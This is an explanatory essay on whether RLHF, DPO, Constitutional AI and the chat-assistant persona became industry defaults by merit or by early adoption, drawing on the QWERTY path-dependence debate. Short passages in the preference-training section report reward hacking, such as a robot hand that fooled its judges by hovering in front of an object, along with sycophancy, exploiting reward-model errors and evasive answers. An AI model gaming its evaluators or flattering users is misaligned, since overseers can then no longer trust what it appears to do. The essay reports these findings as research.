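# Whether early AI alignment techniques and safety practices became industry defaults through early adoption or through merit

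## How a practice can become standard without being the best

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their developers and users intend without causing serious harm. The companies that build large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this in similar ways. They train their models on judgements of which answers are better, teach them to decline harmful requests, and present them as helpful assistants that take turns with a user. They usually publish a long document on each new model's tests and risks, and most leading companies also have a written policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Practices like these are defaults, meaning developers adopt them unless they have a particular reason not to.

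A practice can spread through an industry because it works better than the alternatives, or because one developer happened to use it early and the others found it easier to copy than to start afresh. The two cases look alike from outside, since in both everyone does the same thing and can give a reason for it. The difference matters because a default that won on merit is best left alone, while one that spread because it came first may have kept a better method from being properly tested. Economists have argued over this problem since the 1980s, mostly using the typewriter keyboard as their example, and much of their argument applies to AI.

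### How developers make a chat model

A developer starts with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a very large collection of text. Software breaks the text into tokens, each a word or part of one. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It can reproduce much of what people have written about the world, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions such as exam papers.

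Post-training is the training that follows text prediction and is meant to shape how the model behaves. A developer usually begins with example conversations, from which the model learns to write the assistant's side. Next, the developer typically trains the model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and examples of requests the model should decline. The order and mixture of these methods vary. In principle, a developer can post-train the same base model in quite different ways, so the base model alone cannot explain why so many developers settled on similar methods.

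### The keyboard that stayed

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, not only on the merits of the options. The idea became well known largely through *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), in which Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, asked why computer keyboards still use a layout from the typewriter era.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see, and they jammed when the typist hit keys in quick succession. Sholes started with an alphabetical keyboard and spent six years rearranging it to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

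None of this guaranteed that QWERTY would last. David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars had no jamming problem, and some used a more sensible layout called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

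David traced the change to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter was now worth little to an office without typists who knew its layout, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines slightly more useful to offices. Each new machine in turn gave typists slightly more reason to learn QWERTY. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable to each adopter as more adopt it. Expectations could magnify a small lead, because expecting QWERTY to win was itself a reason to choose it.

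Manufacturers and typists also faced different switching costs, which are what an adopter must spend or lose to change from one practice to another. These were low and falling for manufacturers, who could cheaply fit different keys to their machines, but high for typists, who had already learned the layout. So manufacturers changed the machines to suit the typists. The result was lock-in, a state in which each adopter would lose more than it gained by leaving a practice, even if another practice would serve all of them better.

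### Arthur's model, with numbers

Brian Arthur, an economist also at Stanford, supplied the mathematics. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out a model that reached a journal six years later as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks option A or option B for good. Half of them belong to a group, R, that likes A better. The other half, S, like B better. An adopter's payoff is its own liking for an option plus a fixed gain for every earlier adopter of that option. For a member of S:

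payoff from A = a + s × (number who have chosen A)

payoff from B = b + s × (number who have chosen B)

Here a and b are the group's own liking for each option, and s is the gain from each earlier adopter. A member of S will pick A, against its own taste, once A's payoff is the larger, which happens when

A's lead over B > (b − a) / s.

Suppose members of group S prefer practice B to practice A by 2 units, and each earlier adopter of a practice adds 0.5 units to its appeal. Members of S will choose A once it leads by more than 2 / 0.5 = 4 adopters. At a lead of five, a member of S who chooses A loses 2 units and gains 2.5. Members of group R already choose A, so from then on every newcomer chooses A and its lead can only grow.

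Suppose R is the mirror image of S, preferring A by 2 units, and anyone facing equal payoffs follows their own taste. The order in which people arrive then decides which option wins. While neither option leads by more than four, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads against tails. The first option to lead by five wins. By the standard result for random walks of this kind, A's chance of winning from a lead of x is (x + 5) / 10. That chance is one half at the start and rises to eight tenths if the first three adopters all belong to R, though neither option's intrinsic merit has changed. On average, the contest ends after 25 adopters, however many come later.

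Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better option in the long run, and that even an observer who knows everyone's tastes cannot predict it. Once the market has tipped, a small subsidy to the loser will not reverse the outcome, because the gap in payoffs keeps widening. He also noted that rivals share the market when an option gets worse or more expensive with use, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, and that they can share it when the gains from adoption level off. Two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, coexisted into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

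Engineers improve the technologies that people use, so a technology may be superior partly because it was adopted, which makes merit harder to judge later. By Arthur's account, petrol cars gained their decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. Engineers then spent decades improving petrol engines. A test today between a mature petrol engine and a neglected steam engine would show which is better now, but very little about which would have been better if both had received equal effort. An AI laboratory faces the same difficulty whenever it compares a method it has tuned for years with one it tried for a month.

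### What Liebowitz and Margolis disputed

David's claim that the typewriter industry had moved "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system" holds only if there was a better system. His candidate was the keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

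In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between layouts, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Their article *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) describes the Navy study. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards and rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. Eighteen others had further training on QWERTY and improved by only 28 per cent, from 29 words a minute. But the study compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised their starting speed and lowered their final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak also owned the patent,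 and one keyboard expert of the time reported that Dvorak had run the Navy experiment himself.

These faults make the ten-day figure too weak to support a claim that millions of people were using the wrong keyboard. They do not show that the two keyboards are equal, since the QWERTY group's gain of about 8 words a minute, even doubled, would be less than the Dvorak group's 24.

Liebowitz and Margolis also criticized the theory itself. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a person parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people passed over a better option that was known and feasible. Only the third degree involves an avoidable error. Liebowitz and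 Margolis complained that writers on path dependence cite many examples of the harmless kind and then claim to have shown the harmful kind.

Liebowitz and Margolis thought third-degree cases, in which people make an avoidable mistake, would be rare, and they used one of Arthur's examples to explain why. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from option A and 4 from option B, but B improves faster with use. If every adopter of an option receives the payoff set by its final number of adopters, B is the better choice once there are more than thirty. Arthur's adopters consider only the current payoff, so they all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people who knew the figures and expected a large market could all choose B from the start. If nobody knew the figures, choosing A was bad luck. An avoidable mistake requires someone who knows that B is better but cannot make money from that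 knowledge.

An owner of B could usually outbid an owner of A for early adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the example as two towns competing for firms. If a hundred firms were coming, a landowner in town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract the first arrivals, while a landowner in town B could spend up to 2,090.

### The answers to the sceptics

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, argued that his critics had mistaken an illustration of the theory for the theory itself. An outcome can depend on history and still be efficient, and it needs explaining either way. He held that to establish path dependence, a historian has to show that several stable courses were open at some moment, and that one was selected either without a collective decision or by an actor whose reasons had little to do with the consequences that interest us now. That last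 condition fits AI companies well. A firm might choose a way of presenting its model because customers like it, and so settle a question about safety without having considered it.

David also argued that the burden of proof lay with those who believe QWERTY was best, because economic theory gives no assurance that markets find the best option when there are increasing returns. Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch from QWERTY. David thought this test was circular because it assumes that any real market failure would create a private profit big enough to correct it.

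Later work has narrowed the disagreement a little. Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) used probability calculations and electronic searches to test stories about the keyboard's origins. It found strong support for the view that the keyboard's development was path dependent, though this leaves open whether the outcome was a mistake. On the sceptical side, Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a 2009 laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan that found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. In a laboratory, however, the experimenter decides which product is inferior, which is usually what people disagree about elsewhere.

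Both sides of the theoretical dispute apply to AI. Arthur restricted his model to technologies open to everyone, expressly excluding patented and secret ones. Many of the practices that AI developers share are open in this sense, such as published training methods and types of document. Nobody owns the idea of a safety policy, so nobody can act like the landowner in town B and pay others to try a better one. But a large AI company is more like McCloskey's insurer than a lone typist in 1895. It can test two training methods side by side on its own models and, if one is better, keep much of the benefit whatever its competitors do. Lock-in is therefore more plausible for practices whose value depends on what others do, such as a common format, than for methods a company uses internally.

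### Three explanations and four questions

When every developer does the same thing, the practice may be the best one available, or it may have come first. A third possibility is that everyone faces the same constraint. Developers buy similar chips, learn from much the same internet and answer to similar customers and laws, and might have arrived at one practice independently, in any order. (Sociologists have a related theory, institutional isomorphism, about why organisations in one field grow alike.)

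Small details help to tell these apart. Nobody designing a good keyboard from scratch would arrive at a top row that contains a brand name, so makers who share that row must have copied it. Copying is evidence of where a practice came from but not of how good it is, since a latecomer may sensibly copy something because it already works. Differences between separate communities also help. Arthur's simplest example was the side of the road people drive on. Each country needs one rule, but the rule differs between countries, as one would expect if early accidents decided it. The best evidence about constraints comes when one disappears. QWERTY stayed in use even after machines without typebars removed the reason for it.

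The reason a practice remains standard can also change over time. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that people adopted for sound reasons and could not abandon when conditions changed. His examples included the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Neither merit nor luck alone explains these cases, so it is better to ask four questions about each practice separately than to give a single verdict.

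1. Did developers adopt the practice before anyone had compared it with the alternatives? Dates matter most here, along with controlled comparisons in which the same base model receives two treatments at similar cost. A favourable test that came out after everyone had adopted the practice is evidence of its merit, but it cannot explain why the practice spread.

2. What makes leaving it costly? The places to look are datasets, software, staff skills, customers' habits and regulations that assume the practice. It also matters whether the cost depends on what other developers do. A company that can leave alone, at a price it can afford, is not locked in.

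3. Did anyone know of a better option, and was it feasible? This is Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree. An answer needs results that were available at the time, at a comparable scale, with the extra expense counted. Because of Arthur's point about neglected rivals, "no better option was known" is weaker than "no better option existed".

4. What happened when a better option appeared? Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then in 1977 a rival format, VHS, arrived with a longer recording time, and on Liebowitz and Margolis's account it was outselling Beta within months. Quick switching of that sort is strong evidence against lock-in. When developers stay put, their reasons need checking, and so does what they spend on repairs, because David counted the cost of working around a poor standard as part of the damage.

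A practice can be good even if the first two answers both attribute its status to history. Developers may have adopted it without testing it, then built so much around it that it became hard to abandon, and still have been lucky in their choice. Whether they made an avoidable error depends on the third question, where the evidence is usually thinnest because developers seldom publish the methods they tried and dropped, and nobody has results for the ones they never tried.

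## Training on human preferences

OpenAI published the early history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in unusual detail, including tests against rival methods and a list of ideas its researchers hadn't tried. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The early tests help show how far merit explains why some form of RLHF became standard.

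### From simulated robots to summaries

Researchers had trained software agents on human ratings since the late 2000s, mostly on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with large neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A contractor watched two one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a backflip. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

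The obvious alternative was imitation, in which the agent copies a person's demonstration. Christiano and colleagues set it aside because people can't easily demonstrate the movements of a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, though they can recognise a good backflip. They mainly tested their method against agents trained on the task's true score and agents trained on the choices of a program that always picked the higher-scoring clip. These tests showed that human comparisons could substitute for a known score, but not that they worked better than demonstrations. That question matters more for language, because people can write good answers themselves.

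*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and compared it with supervised training on human-written examples. For summaries, labellers preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one on 97 per cent of Reddit posts and 80 per cent of news articles. They also preferred it to the human-written reference summaries, 96 and 84 per cent of the time. But the RLHF model scored lower than the supervised one on a standard automatic measure of overlap with the reference summaries, and labellers slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of the text to the RLHF model.

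The RLHF model also copied whole sentences, 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked thirty summaries from each dataset, 26 of the RLHF model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 of the supervised model's. The researchers also suspected that some labellers looked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The method succeeded in finding what labellers rewarded, but this wasn't quite what they had wanted it to find.

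OpenAI's next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, started from a model that had already learned from example summaries. The team then repeatedly collected a batch of comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and optimised the language model against it. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). The earlier figure on the same collection of Reddit posts was 96 per cent, but the lower figure is probably more informative because OpenAI now worked closely with its labellers.

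### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same loop to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. With the help of about 40 contractors, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The team called the result InstructGPT and compared it with five other versions of GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

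| Rival version of GPT-3 | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| No further training | 85% |
| No further training, but a prompt with worked examples | 71% |
| Training on demonstrations only | 73% |
| Training on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| Training on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

These figures come from separate tests, so they don't rank the rivals against one another. In the full results, a good prompt improved GPT-3, demonstrations improved it further, and RLHF improved it further still. Labellers preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The RLHF training used about 1.6 per cent as much computing power as training GPT-3 had.

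In this test, though, the RLHF model learned from the same demonstrations as the supervised model, plus the rankings, and its training used about twelve times as much computing power. The result shows that adding rankings helps, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had spent the same money on more demonstrations.

The main measure was labeller preference, which is also what RLHF trains for. A second group of labellers, who hadn't produced any of the training data, gave similar verdicts, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of the labellers who trained it. Results on other measures were mixed. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (21 against 41 per cent). It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request, and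 it was no less biased.

Ouyang and colleagues named several alternatives that they did not test. Labellers could edit or critique answers instead of ranking them, and developers could train directly on the better answers without reinforcement learning. Developers could also filter harmful documents out of a base model's training data. An earlier study by others had found that filtering reduced harmful output but made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Ouyang and colleagues suggested adding filtering to RLHF and did not compare the two methods.

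Two more ambitious proposals, debate and amplification, date from 2018. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of models that handle its parts. OpenAI's researchers regarded RLHF as a building block for both, so they had no reason to choose between RLHF and these proposals.

A month later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested one of the untried ideas. A person comments on an answer, the model writes several revisions, and the developer trains the model on the revision that best fits the comments. On a simple test, removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, and a version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time. Written feedback carries more information than a ranking, but in early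 2022 only the largest models could make much use of it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The RLHF Book, an online textbook whose author worked on the open model Tülu 3, credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's success and says that much of the field's interest in post-training then turned to RLHF in early 2023. By the middle of that year, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using it too. ChatGPT's popularity was weaker evidence for the method than the InstructGPT tests, because the product combined RLHF with a strong base model and a free chat page, and nobody could tell which of these mattered most.

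The other companies didn't discover RLHF independently. The 2017 paper had three authors at DeepMind, which is part of Google. Two of its OpenAI authors, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, also worked on the 2019 paper and later co-founded Anthropic. These researchers already knew how to make the method work, so it would have been the natural thing to try first wherever they went.

### How a comparison becomes a training signal

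An InstructGPT labeller saw between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one reading of the prompt yields many comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, links these numbers to the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

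If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A reward gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Because the chance depends only on the gap, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it.

The training program adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair it computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

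loss = −log P(the answer the labeller preferred wins)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the program makes a larger correction. The reward model can't predict labellers' choices perfectly, because labellers disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models in one of OpenAI's experiments predicted labellers' choices with 72 per cent accuracy.

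Next comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this tends to produce strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen. So Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

adjusted score = r − β × log(p / p₀)

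Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. With β at 0.5, its reward must be about 1.15 higher to offset the penalty.

InstructGPT's training objective also had a third term, which kept training the model to predict ordinary text. Without it, RLHF made the model worse at several standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax, meaning what a developer gives up to make a model behave better, and the extra term removed most of it. They wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", so developers can adopt a method because it preserves a model's other abilities as well as because it aligns the model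 well.

### Doing without the reward model

For the last step, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each change to the language model small. PPO is awkward to run because, besides the model in training, the developer needs the starting model, the reward model and a fourth network that estimates how well an answer is likely to score.

A shortcut was already implicit in the 2019 paper. Ziegler and colleagues noted that the adjusted score has a known best solution, in which

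p is proportional to p₀ × e^(r/β).

Suppose the starting model has two possible answers, A and B, which it gives equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1. If β is 0.5, the ideal model gives A e² (about 7.4) times as often as B, or 88 per cent of the time. A weaker penalty would bring that figure closer to 100.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, runs this formula backwards. If rewards determine the ideal model's probabilities, then the probabilities also reveal the rewards:

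r = β × log(p / p₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the gap between their rewards. In the example, A's implied reward is 0.5 × log(0.88 / 0.5), or about 0.28, and B's is 0.5 × log(0.12 / 0.5), or about −0.72. The gap is 1, as it should be. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the labellers' choices. The developer no longer has to train a separate reward model or generate answers during training.

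DPO therefore keeps most of RLHF's assumptions. It uses the same pairs of answers, the same formula for human choice and the same penalty for leaving the starting model. In its basic form it also learns from a fixed set of pairs, which the 2019 experiments suggest might hurt on some tasks. Ziegler and colleagues compared models trained on judgements of only the starting model's text with models trained on judgements of new text collected throughout training. Fresh judgements made no difference for simple changes of style. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh judgements 64 or 71 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). A developer can collect new pairs and run DPO again, but this makes the method less simple.

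Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simplifies PPO in another way. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's score with the group's average, so GRPO doesn't need the fourth network. It still needs scores, but they don't have to come from human preferences.

### What human judges miss

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) catalogued the method's faults just after it became standard. The paper separated problems that better practice could fix, such as careless or unrepresentative labellers, from fundamental ones that would need a different method or additional safeguards.

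One fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly. In a 2022 study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. Training on approval can also reward behavior that misleads people. In another experiment they describe, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the judges saw only a flat image. The hand learned to move in front of the object, so the judges couldn't tell that it wasn't grasping anything.

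Language models show a related fault called sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's views at the expense of accuracy. Preference training may contribute to it because people like agreement, but base models are sycophantic too, and the tendency can increase with model size. Casper and colleagues concluded that RLHF had not fixed sycophancy and sometimes made it worse, but that it was unclear how much of it RLHF caused.

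Another side effect was that InstructGPT gave long, evasive answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. Developers can change such instructions without abandoning the method. But the RLHF Book, which includes material from 2026, still warns of a bias towards long answers and of models that exploit errors in the reward model, so these faults have persisted despite several years of attempts to fix them.

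### Other judges

Anthropic published Constitutional AI, its alternative to human judges, in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. The developer writes a list of principles. In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. The developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of human comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning as before. Anthropic's original version still used human judgements of helpfulness and replaced only those of harmfulness.

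This saves a great deal of human labour and puts the standard of judgement in writing, where people can read and dispute it. But Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this method, like RLHF, optimises a model towards a fixed account of human values, which will fit badly once circumstances change. His argument is philosophical and doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice. He accepts that a fixed account is often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and reserves his concern for systems that act more independently.

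Verifiable rewards are a bigger departure because they need no judge of preference. Software can check a mathematics answer against the known solution, or run a program through a set of tests. The RLHF Book dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the Tülu 3 project in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model in early 2025. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, equal to about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million hours DeepSeek had used to train the base model. Developers have since given reinforcement learning a larger share of their computing power.

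Developers now use preference data more narrowly. In the RLHF Book's account of current post-training, it shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, while supervised examples teach the question-and-answer format and verifiable rewards improve mathematics and programming. Developers still need preference data for much of what users ask, because no automated check can determine whether a reply to an anxious person is kind or whether an explanation suits a beginner.

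Company documents broadly support this account. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six series of models over three years. He describes RLHF and similar techniques as the cornerstone of alignment training, with a growing reliance on model-generated data. Documents from Mistral, which he left out of the main survey because it published so little on the subject, show how approaches vary. Mistral trained an instruction-following version of its Mixtral model with DPO on pairs of answers, while the documentation for Magistral, a later reasoning model, discusses alignment only for problems with verifiable solutions.

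It is hard to tell how much of the remaining preference data comes from people. Chalkidis found that recent documents often leave out how companies collect human feedback, so a developer could replace most of its human judges without outsiders noticing.

### What developers replaced and what they kept

RLHF had more evidence behind it when it was adopted than the QWERTY keyboard did. OpenAI tested it against prompting, demonstrations and two public datasets before other companies took it up, and it clearly outperformed them on real customer requests. But developers adopted it before anyone had compared it with spending the same amount on demonstrations, or with edits and written criticism at full scale.

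Later attempts to find a cheaper substitute also count in favour of preference training. LIMA, a 2023 study, suggested that a small set of well-chosen examples might be enough to align a model, and a number of papers after ChatGPT offered similar methods. The RLHF Book reports that a few thousand examples did improve scores on popular tests of chat quality, but that the gains didn't always carry over to harder tasks. It concludes that leading developers can't easily do without preference training. A book on RLHF may be biased towards that conclusion, but companies kept using preference training even though they were free to switch to the cheaper method and had a strong reason to.

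Abandoning preference training would be somewhat difficult for a developer because it has contracts with labelling firms, staff who know the method and large collections of paired answers. Public datasets and code libraries also make it easier to continue. But hardly any of this difficulty depends on what other companies do, since a developer that trains its model in an unusual way can sell it to the same customers. Preference training therefore doesn't qualify as lock-in.

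Developers' behaviour also suggests that the industry was not stuck with its first choice. Within about three years, it had replaced the optimiser, the judge and, in some cases, the use of preferences altogether. DPO spread quickly because it worked with paired data that developers already had. Anthropic changed the judge within a year of InstructGPT, and verifiable rewards took over much of the training for mathematics and programming soon after they proved useful.

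Pairwise comparison is the part that has lasted, and the case that it lasted on merit is good but incomplete. People find comparisons easy to make, and the same data suits several training programs. The written-feedback method of 2022 failed with most models of its time because they couldn't follow comments, so it is hard to call neglecting it an avoidable error. Models have improved enormously since then, and the method might do much better now. But comparisons have had years of tuning in the meantime, so a quick test of the two today would put written feedback at a disadvantage, which is Arthur's problem of the neglected rival.

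Copying is clearest in the goals developers train towards. Chalkidis found that all the companies he surveyed define alignment as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and that they rarely explain who chose these aims or which comes first when they conflict. Ouyang and colleagues took a nearly identical list, "helpful, honest, and harmless", from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic, though separate teams might have arrived at such general words on their own. Chalkidis argues that the field has not moved beyond that paper's framework. Askell and her co-authors drew up the list for a general-purpose assistant that talks with its user.

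## The chat assistant as the standard character of a language model

ChatGPT, Claude and most of their rivals write as the same character, a polite and knowledgeable AI that answers a user's requests. Researchers call this character the Assistant. A base model can just as well continue a novel, a legal brief or a quarrel between strangers, so developers had to choose the Assistant and train their models to write as it. In 2020, people playing a game were already getting base models to write as a similar character.

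### From a game to a research project

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model continues whatever the player types. Players could write their own scenarios from December 2019, and one player later said that a conversation with a friendly, helpful AI was among the most popular. A commenter in *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020), a discussion thread on the website MetaFilter, described how to set up such a conversation. The player imagined that the conversation was already on the web, wrote the introduction that would appear above it, and added a few lines for each speaker. GPT-3, which powered the game's paid version, then continued the transcript. Another commenter found the replies easier to interpret if they treated the program as a person, because people look for meaning in an odd remark from a person but dismiss the same remark from a machine.

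Anthropic's researchers used the same method at greater length a year later. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a system on which they could study alignment directly, and they chose a general assistant because it could go wrong in many ways. They defined an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, and said they chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. Honesty included calibration, so answers a model gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right 80 per cent of the time. They also acknowledged that the aims conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

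To get this behaviour from a base model, the researchers placed 14 invented conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, before the user's request. Two of them had written the conversations ad hoc, before the team built any tests. The assistant in the conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, and never had to refuse anything. Even so, the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, which the researchers attributed to the "personality" that the conversations implied.

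Contractors then made about 6,000 comparisons between models and seemed to prefer the full prompt to a version with a single conversation. But all the models compared were versions of one assistant. The team left out unprompted models because they would rarely have kept to a conversational format.

Anthropic may not have known about the game. A base model continues documents, so giving it a transcript is the obvious way to get answers from it, and both groups could easily have found the method independently.

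### From a prompt to a product

A long prompt takes up space and computing power at every request. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to behave as though the prompt were always there, a method they called context distillation. If C is the prompt and X is any text that follows, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

D(p₀(X given C), p(X))

Here p₀ is the original model's prediction with the prompt, p is the new model's prediction without it, and D measures the gap between them. This differs from ordinary training on the prompt. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt predicts 64 next, while a model trained on that list learns to predict similar lists and is not especially likely to start at 64. Distillation let the model act as the Assistant without the prompt, and it worked nearly as well as the prompt itself. Contractors preferred the prompted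 model about 53 per cent of the time.

Human feedback built on this. The paper's co-author Jared Kaplan posted the instructions for contractors online under the name jareddk, with the heading "Train an AI assistant to be helpful and honest". Contractors who followed them judged which of two answers came from the better assistant, so they couldn't express a preference for another kind of character.

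OpenAI developed its version of the Assistant from customers' requests, which it had used to train InstructGPT. For ChatGPT, it added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines, and it released the result free on the web in November 2022. Other developers could now imitate a finished product, and some seem to have borrowed Anthropic's wording too. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reprints the default instructions for Meta's Llama models, which begin "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and go on to rule out harmful content. These words are common, but their resemblance to Anthropic's list looks like copying.

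### The argument of "the void"

In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued that this history left the Assistant badly underspecified. To continue a politician's speech, a base model needs some representation of the politician, which it can build from the many speeches in its training data. In 2021 there were no capable AI assistants, so the training data contained no transcripts of them. Given Anthropic's prompt, the model therefore had to predict the words of a speaker about whom it had almost no evidence.

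The three aims left much of the character undefined, because they describe how it should treat people but not what it cares about or why it is helping them. A novelist who knew only that a character was helpful, honest and harmless would have to invent nearly everything else. A base model given only those traits draws the rest from whatever in its training data seems closest, including science fiction.

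The argument also covers later models. Once ChatGPT was public, people wrote about it constantly, and their writing entered the training data of the models that followed. Those models had plenty of evidence about AI assistants, but it described characters that earlier models had improvised. An accidental trait of the first assistants could therefore become a standard trait of later ones. Nostalgebraist was especially concerned that people write in great detail about AI systems turning against humans, and much less about what a good one would be like.

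If this is right, the Assistant has increasing returns, because each new assistant adds to the text that makes the next one easier to produce, much as each QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful. A developer that trains on the web is therefore affected by its competitors' assistants, whether it wants to be or not.

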